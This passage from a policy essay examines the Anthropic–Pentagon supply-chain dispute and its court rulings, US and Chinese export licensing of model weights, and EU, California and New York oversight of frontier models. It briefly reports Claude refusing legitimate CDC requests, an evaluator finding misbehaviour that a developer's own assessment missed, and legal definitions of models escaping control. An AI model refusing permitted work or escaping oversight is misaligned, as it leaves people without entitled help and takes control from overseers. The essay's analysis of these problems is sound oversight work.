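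The department worried that Anthropic wanted a say in military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but a commander under attack can't wait for a company's executives to answer the phone. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

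On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He threatened that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

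Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation of March 3 was narrower. It excluded Anthropic from the department's supply chain under two laws that let officials keep risky technology out of government systems.

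The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The email, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*, suggests that they disagreed only about a phrase in the section on bulk data collection. Michael wanted to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with". The original wording seems to require a law that authorises the practice, while Michael's might allow anything that no law forbids.

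### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sends challenges under one of the laws straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic brought its other claims before Lin in California. Lin suspended the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other law on September 25, by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* goes through that decision point by point. The two courts compare as follows:

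| Issue | Lin, in California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who the law covers | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it stated its limits openly | Yes, because it trains Claude to refuse tasks |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
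| Notice to Anthropic | It should have come first | It could come afterwards |
| Milder measures | Nothing shows that the department considered any | A "clean break" was reasonable |

The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's finding that Anthropic lacked a bad motive, and accepted that the company restricted Claude with "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But it held that motive did not matter under the law it was applying. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude to stop the model from performing certain tasks.

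This reading applies well beyond one contract, because all the leading developers use the safeguard that the majority called manipulation. The National Law Review adds that the reading could cover a software company simply because the company can cut off a customer who hasn't paid. An agency head must still find that excluding the supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority did not apply that test very strictly.

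Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" must mean something deceptive or subversive because it appears beside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She wrote that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

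The two courts disagreed about why the department acted, which the different laws do not explain. The D.C. Circuit majority reasoned that the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its terms. Lin relied on the department's own four-page justification, in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. That is strong evidence that criticism played some part. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the exclusion from the department's supply chain, while Lin was also reviewing Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott order. Those were far more openly punitive, and the government conceded that no statute authorised the boycott.

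On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is surprising, because the ruling could affect any supplier able to update its software. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

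For now, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. It had set a September 30 deadline for ending all activities involving Anthropic, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Lin's injunction still blocks the wider measures, so other agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can use it in unrelated work. When she ruled, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

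### How far the judges deferred

The government's lawyers argued that judicial deference is "at its apex" when a secretary predicts a threat to national security, according to Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign*. The D.C. Circuit largely agreed. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

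The court had signalled this approach in April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains vital technology during an active conflict (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*).

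Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but held that no degree of deference could replace missing evidence. Michael had warned in his justification that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it did not have the access needed to do this, and the government did not contest that evidence. The government then argued that Anthropic might hide restrictions in a future version. Lin was not persuaded, because the department tests every new version and decides when to use it.

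Katsas took the worry about future versions more seriously. At the May hearing, he said that AI would be "totally different" three months later, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The department's tests might also miss a refusal that appears only in rare circumstances. Anthropic knows its models better than any customer does, yet METR found that the company's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 missed some mild misbehaviour.

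Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the same hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If opacity were reason enough to exclude a supplier, the department could not buy advanced AI from anyone. Anthropic differed from other suppliers in that it had told the department which uses it opposed.

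The majority also relied on two incidents. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The second incident concerned an overseas military operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in it. The government saw this as a sign that the company might interfere, but Amodei had told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The incidents show that safeguards can block legitimate work and that usage terms can cause confusion at a bad time, but they are little evidence that Anthropic would secretly weaken a military system.

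Neither ruling depended on whether Anthropic was right about what Claude can safely do. Lin treated the company's warnings as speech on a matter of public concern, which the government may not punish even if the speaker is wrong. The D.C. Circuit majority considered Anthropic's reasons irrelevant to whether the company posed a supply-chain risk.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon as the department was cutting ties with Anthropic. Hegseth's January instruction applied to every AI contract. If officials followed it, OpenAI's agreement permits any lawful use, including lawful forms of the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

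OpenAI and the department had reportedly also agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo of February 27, which The Information later published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. He had just lost the Pentagon's business to a competitor, so his description is weak evidence of how the safety layer works. The California order mentions the agreement only because the government cited the memo as a reason to distrust Anthropic, and neither lawsuit tested OpenAI's terms.

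A technical layer could be stronger than Anthropic's prohibitions, since it might block a request instead of relying on the customer's promise. But if it blocked something lawful in the middle of an operation, the department would face the same problem it complained of with Claude. If it blocked only what the law already forbids, it would help enforce the law but add no limit of OpenAI's own. In either case, OpenAI could verify compliance only if it had some view of how the military uses its models, which Anthropic did not have with Claude Gov.

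### Should a supplier limit lawful military use?

The government's best argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the laws on surveillance and weapons, but neither voters nor soldiers choose Anthropic's executives. MeriTalk reported that after the D.C. Circuit's April order, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". If every supplier banned its own list of uses, commanders would also have to plan around terms written by people who aren't responsible for the outcome.

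*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, also makes a practical argument, that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system "reserves control over lawful military uses". If a weapon sometimes does not fire because of its maker's restrictions, people can be killed, even if the maker meant well.

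Anthropic's side can answer that a company is not commanding anybody when it declines to supply something. The department could still buy another model or build one. Anthropic also knew things about Claude that the department didn't, because it had trained the model and studied how it fails. A model can be unfit for a lawful use, just as an aircraft can be unsafe to fly in a storm even if no law forbids it. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit, so some people who have run the armed forces support the view that a supplier may set such limits.

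The two sides were closer in principle than their public statements suggest. Lin recorded that no one disputed the department's right to choose its own AI supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. Thayer agrees that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The two sides differ over whether a developer can attach conditions when it supplies a model, and over what the government may do to a developer that tries to.

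On the first point, the government has the better case once a model is part of a weapon or a command system. It needs to know beforehand what the model will do, and it can't rely on an unclear contract term for that. But this justifies only refusing or ending the contract. The designation also kept Anthropic out of other companies' work for the department, and a developer that can expect this treatment is less free to refuse the government's terms. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The D.C. Circuit majority was sceptical of the harm, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Few other suppliers, however, could absorb such a loss.

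Anthropic's refusal also had a limited effect on what the military can do. It kept Anthropic's model out of uses the company considered unsafe, but the military could still pursue those uses with another company's model. Hegseth had said that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI was ready with a deal.

### Who could check either side

The department knew fairly well what it was buying. Before it put a new version of Claude into service, its staff and outside cloud providers tested the model's security and behaviour with prompts that imitated real tasks. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Once the model was in service, nobody outside the government could check whether the department respected the two prohibitions.

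The decision to designate Anthropic received much less scrutiny than the model had. The department's rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law Lin applied also requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth did not discuss any in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the designation only after it had sued.

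As far as Lin's account shows, no outsider checked Anthropic's judgment either. The company based its view of autonomous weapons on its own training and testing, and METR's reviews of its models dealt with sabotage and automated research. Independent testers with security clearances could have measured how often Claude misidentifies targets in realistic simulations, without having to decide whether the military should use autonomous weapons.

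## Export licences for AI models in the United States and China

Under export control, a government decides whether a developer may supply a model to somebody else, whereas in the dispute over Claude the Pentagon was a customer that wanted the model on its own terms. A licensing officer can stop a transfer before it happens, which none of the evaluators inside Anthropic or OpenAI can do. The United States issued a licensing rule for model weights in January 2025 and abandoned it four months later. China proposed its own in October 2026.

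### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export licensing system. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner". A company therefore exports model weights when it copies them to a server abroad, even if it owns the server.

Sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreigner inside the United States is officially called a "deemed export". According to BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, it can happen through inspection, conversation or writing. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the American research laboratory SLAC, explains that the technology is in effect exported to the person's country of citizenship. If a company lets an Indian engineer in San Francisco read a model's controlled source code, it has exported the code to India.

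BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers nearly everything in the United States, but an exporter needs a licence only where another provision requires one. The regulations exclude most published software, so they normally do not apply to open weights.

These definitions fit weights better than access to a model. Someone who uses a model through a website receives answers, not weights or source code, and an answer about a browser flaw reveals little about how the model works. Yet the June 2026 order against Fable 5 required approval before any foreign national could use it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned businesses that allowing foreign staff access to such a model might be a deemed export, even if the access was only through software that sends the model requests automatically.

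### Licence requirements by letter

The Commerce Department usually imposes a licence requirement by publishing a rule that names a category of goods. Several of its regulations also let it write to a single company to "inform" it that a particular transfer needs a licence. The requirement then applies at once, without public comment. In August 2022 Nvidia received such a letter about selling its A100 and H100 chips to China. The Fable 5 order also came by letter, and Greenberg Traurig calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

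A letter is quick, but competitors can't learn from it what they must do to avoid one.

Exporters have limited scope to challenge US export-control decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", but it exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to argue that an agency ignored evidence or acted arbitrarily. An exporter can still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers, though the second argument is hard to win. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend trade restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that officials had probably broken a clear command in the statute.

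A developer that thinks officials misread a jailbreak report therefore has weak grounds for a court challenge. It has a stronger case if it argues that answering a foreigner's questions is not an export, because it would then be disputing the limits of the government's power rather than its judgment.

### The January 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration issued its rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in its last days in office. The stated reasons were largely about misuse. Officials expected advanced models to help people without specialist training develop weapons of mass destruction, and to support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

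The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS treated the amount of computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A developer can calculate this figure before training ends, so it can predict whether the rule will apply. But the figure indicates little about what a model has learned. A model below the threshold that was trained on dangerous biological data could do more harm than a model above it that writes advertisements.

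The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded open-weight models from its export controls. It also excluded any closed model less powerful than the most powerful open one, reasoning that its marginal risk was small when a more powerful model was already openly available. Each stronger open model could therefore release more closed models from control, however dangerous they were.

For the remaining models, a developer needed a licence to send weights anywhere in the world, unless an exception applied. The main one, in eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, had three conditions:

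- The recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 allied jurisdictions, such as Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom.
- The recipient was not located in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Russia.
- The recipient stored the weights in a facility that met specified security requirements.

If the recipient were headquartered anywhere else, BIS would start from a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This presumption covered companies from friendly countries such as Israel and Singapore.

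BIS also claimed control over closed models trained abroad if the developer had used chips covered by its rules. Since most advanced chips depend on American technology, few closed models would have been outside its control. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this, or that foreign developers would know about it.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule would have burdened companies and treated dozens of countries as second-tier partners. The announcement did not discuss whether the weights of advanced models were dangerous.

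BIS promised to repeal the rule formally and write a replacement, but the exception for model weights was still in the Code of Federal Regulations on August 7, 2026. The law firm Pillsbury says companies have to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Since no developer had to apply for a licence under the rule, nobody knows how strictly BIS would have judged an application.

### China's draft of October 2026

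China is adapting a system it has used since 2001. Its commerce ministry keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies either may not export or may export only with a licence. According to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*, companies need no licence to export technologies outside the catalogue, but they must register the contract.

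In August 2020, while President Trump was forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content-recommendation technology to its catalogue of restricted exports. Exporters of restricted technology needed a letter of intent from the authorities before negotiating and a permit before the transfer (Taipei Times, *China to curb some AI tech exports*, 2020). This order is sensible because officials can object before the company has promised anything to a buyer.

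On October 16, 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The bans would cover AI that generates malicious code able to attack critical systems, and models trained on "core data", China's most sensitive category. Tools that find software flaws would need a licence if they met certain benchmarks. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out the details in English.

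For general-purpose models, a developer would need a licence to export core technology if the model met any one of three tests:

- The developer trained it with at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).
- It ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities at the time of export.

Core technology includes more than the finished weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists source code, architecture, important checkpoints (copies saved during training) and methods for making training more efficient. A company could therefore need a licence to share any of these abroad, even if it did not export the model itself.

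The first test uses the same figure as the American rule, and no Chinese model had met it as of October 20. Those with the most training had used about a fifth of that amount, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, met the second test. More will follow, since Alibaba plans models with five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Developers could avoid the rule by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

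The third test is the least predictable because the draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ. They may measure overall performance, specialised skills, how often people use a model, training efficiency or safety. Read literally, the draft could require a company to get a licence because its model was among the ten safest in the world.

A separate entry covers models trained on "important data", a broader category than core data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that a model would be exempt from this entry if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met further conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing that data. The model could still need a licence under the other tests.

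### Websites, interfaces and open releases

Foreign customers could keep using a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface without the developer needing a licence. Lightweight versions that run on a phone or laptop would not need one either. The commerce ministry reasons that control depends on whether restricted technology leaves China, and a customer who only sends prompts never receives the model.

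This makes sense if the aim is to protect Chinese technology from foreign competitors, which ChinaTalk considers the main purpose of the rules on frontier models. It does much less to prevent misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the model's answers, not a copy of it. The ministry emphasised misuse when it announced the draft, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, but its examples were technologies for writing and modifying malicious code, which have a separate entry. The American order of June 2026 took the opposite approach by restricting the use of a model that never left Anthropic's control.

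China would not require a licence to export technology that is already public, including open model weights. A company publishing restricted weights for the first time would still be exporting them, but could get an "automatic" licence, which the ministry says would let exports go ahead almost as soon as the company reports them. Officials would know about the release beforehand, but if approval really is automatic, they would not have time for tests like those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. ChinaTalk also points out that developers have a reason to publish their largest models before the final rules arrive.

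### Registration while the list is a draft

One part of the announcement, a registration requirement, took effect immediately. Since October 16, Chinese companies have had to register before exporting any technology on the draft list, and the requirement also covers exports already under way. They must register if they sell the technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. The ministry can add other cases.

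The rule on changes of control responds to a dispute over Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the purchase in December 2025, and Chinese authorities had it reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects similar deals to need an export licence. Without this requirement, a buyer could obtain a model's weights without a licence by buying the company that holds them.

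Registration is not a licence. Companies decide for themselves whether a planned export is on the list, then report the recipient, the country, the technology, its use and its expected value, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Registration has not stopped releases so far. Within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, which cited an account run by China's state broadcaster.

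The public comment period closed on November 15. On December 1, Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) described the final scope as still undecided, and no final list appears to have been published since.

### What a licensing officer would examine

The two systems ask different questions about a transfer:

| Question | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
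| Who receives the model? | Decisive: depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters | Exporters report the recipient and the intended use |
| Where does it go? | Barred for some countries, with security conditions elsewhere | Exporters report the country; the ministry promises easier terms for some exports within the World AI Cooperation Organization |
| What could it do in the wrong hands? | Inferred from training computation | Separate entries for malicious code and finding software flaws; general models judged by size, computation or ranking |
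| Who keeps control of the weights? | The storage site must meet security requirements | Easier terms if the developer runs the model on its own foreign servers |

The American officer would mainly have judged whether a recipient was likely to leak the weights or pass them to an adversary. This affects the risk of misuse, but the review would not have shown whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, even though fear of such help was one of the reasons for the rule.

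China's draft covers particular dangerous abilities more specifically than the US system does, at least for cyberattacks. Its biological entries include methods for making pathogens more dangerous, but none of the AI entries described by Akin covers a model that could teach someone to use those methods. Neither system makes a licence depend on how well a model resists jailbreaks. This matters less for a transfer of weights, since the recipient could remove the safeguards anyway.

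### Moving weights to Singapore

Suppose a developer wants to run a closed model in Singapore. The model has 2.5 trillion parameters and was trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and no open model is as powerful.

If the developer were American and the 2025 rule were in force, it could send the weights without a licence to its own data centre in Singapore, or to a Japanese company's data centre there, provided that the site was secure enough. To send them to a Singaporean company in the same city, it would have to apply for a licence and should expect a refusal, because of where the recipient is headquartered. In Hong Kong, even the developer's own data centre would not qualify for the exception.

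If the developer were Chinese and the draft were final, sending the weights to its own data centre would still be an export, but the developer could probably get an automatic licence. It would need an ordinary licence to give a Singaporean customer a copy, even if it kept all the intellectual property. It could avoid needing either licence by leaving the weights in China and letting the customer use the model over the internet.

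For now, the Chinese developer only has to register. This requirement clearly applies to the customer's copy, which involves licensing technology for use abroad. It is less certain to apply to a copy in the developer's own data centre, where the owner and user may both stay the same. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be meant to cover sharing within a corporate group.

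Under both systems, the company could easily transfer the model to its own data centre in Singapore. The American exception would require no application, and the Chinese licence would be close to a formality. Neither system would require an official to test what the model can do or check whom the company lets use it once it is running.

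## What EU, California and New York law lets outsiders examine

The European Union, California and New York regulate the release of models, whereas export licensing mainly governs who receives them. Their laws require the largest developers to write down how they assess severe risks and to show part of that work to officials or the public. None requires officials to judge a model safe before its release, but the EU can order a model off the market afterwards.

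| Question | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | Same as California |
| In force? | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| What must exist at launch? | A risk assessment, which signatories of a voluntary code submit as a model report | A public transparency report | A public transparency report and a company disclosure statement |
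| Must an outsider test the model? | Yes under the code, with exceptions | No, but the developer must disclose how far it used outsiders | Same as California |
| Can officials withdraw it as unsafe? | Yes | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power |

### What a developer must write down

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would fall under these rules but not California's. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents. These duties also apply to developers of open-weight models with systemic risk.

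The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories write a general safety framework and then a report on each model, with the test results and the reasons for accepting the remaining risk. They choose their own criteria for acceptable risk but must state them in the framework and promise to go ahead only if the model meets them. A reader of both documents can therefore compare the decision with a stated standard, which METR could not do for gpt-oss.

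California's SB 53 also starts from the company's own framework. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the review of evidence before a release. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results.

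California's SB 53 sets no standard for how developers assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers must describe "whether and how" they do so, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025). A company could therefore comply with a framework that commits it to very little.

The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's text. It covers the same ten subjects but requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles them, which gives New York somewhat better grounds to object to a vague framework.

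### Which dangers count

The California and New York laws both define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

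The cyberattack part of the definition does not cover harm from a criminal who uses a model to find software flaws but directs the attack personally. The US government feared roughly this danger from Fable 5. A developer may assess the risk anyway, but neither state's law clearly requires it.

The two laws handle marginal risk better. They exclude information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer can point to a textbook or a search engine but not to a competitor's chatbot. This prevents the ratchet described earlier, but the developer still sets the thresholds in its framework and can take competitors' models into account when it does so.

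### Who sees the evidence

In the EU, officials see more than the public does. Signatories give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. A model report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though a developer acting in good faith can send an interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Signatories publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

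The AI Office therefore receives the company's full argument for release, which few outsiders have ever seen, but it may not receive it until launch day. The Office could still act then against a model offered as an online service, but it would be too late to act against one whose weights had been openly released.

California's SB 53 makes most of the required documents public, but developers can redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law does not expressly give any official the right to inspect that version routinely. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries, normally every three months, of the risks from models that companies use internally. These may alert officials to a dangerous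 model well before its release.

New York created an office for this work within its Department of Financial Services. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment in September. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review the frameworks and will evaluate advanced AI systems independently, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. This could give the state technical advice independent of developers. But the Act doesn't require companies to give the centre unreleased models or versions without safeguards, so the centre may have to test what any customer can buy.

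Officials also need a way to learn what a company has left out. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general or federal authorities. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on the investigation.

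Such a rule would have helped someone who knew that a company had bypassed its own safety board. It may do little for outside evaluators, because legislators removed contractors from the protections before passing the bill. An evaluator who works at a developer's office but for another organisation probably doesn't count as the developer's employee.

### The EU's rule on external evaluators

The code of practice comes closest to making outside testing compulsory. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

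- **A similar model:** The developer can show that the new model is at least about as safe as one whose risks it already understands. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk.
- **No evaluator:** The developer searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not find anyone suitable. It must then take the added uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

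The exception for similar models saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer judges whether the models are similar, and may miss a change that an outsider would have found. The exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator responds to a real shortage, but it also lets a company go without one when its poor access or restrictive contracts have put evaluators off. The AI Office would need to check what terms the company offered as well as how long it searched.

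After release, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. This access is closer to what AISI had with Fable 5 than to what METR now has at Anthropic. The evaluators can establish what the model does, but the rule does not entitle them to read internal messages or attend the meeting where executives approve the launch.

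### How California and New York dropped stricter rules

Legislators in both states first proposed much stricter rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire outside auditors and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have sued to stop a violation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

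California's SB 53 came out of an expert report that Governor Newsom commissioned. An earlier draft required annual audits of whether a company followed its own safety protocols. The audits would have started in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed the audits to answer the bill's opponents and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company now has to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but it can lawfully report that none did.

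New York dropped a more direct limit on releases. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), would have barred large developers from releasing any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would also have had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them. The attorney general could have sought a court order against a violation, or penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

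Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism has some force, since the bill did not define how much risk was unreasonable and a developer might have found out only in court. But judges apply standards of reasonable care to other dangerous products. Instead of deleting the prohibition, the legislature could have had an agency define the term.

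The final text, which Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, also drops both the duty to record tests in enough detail to repeat them and the express power to seek a court order. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

Illinois has since adopted the audit requirement that California rejected. Under a law signed in July 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their safety frameworks. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

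OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*.

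TechNet's objection is strongest where a framework is vague. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran a promised test before a launch, but whether it applied "appropriate" safeguards is much harder to check. In both cases the auditor reviews compliance with the framework, not the release decision, as in the yearly review that Anthropic already commissions.

### Who can block or withdraw a model

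Only the EU has an express power to take a model off the market for safety reasons. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can proceed in stages:

1. It asks the developer for documents and information.
2. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt this by issuing an alert.
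3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
4. It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

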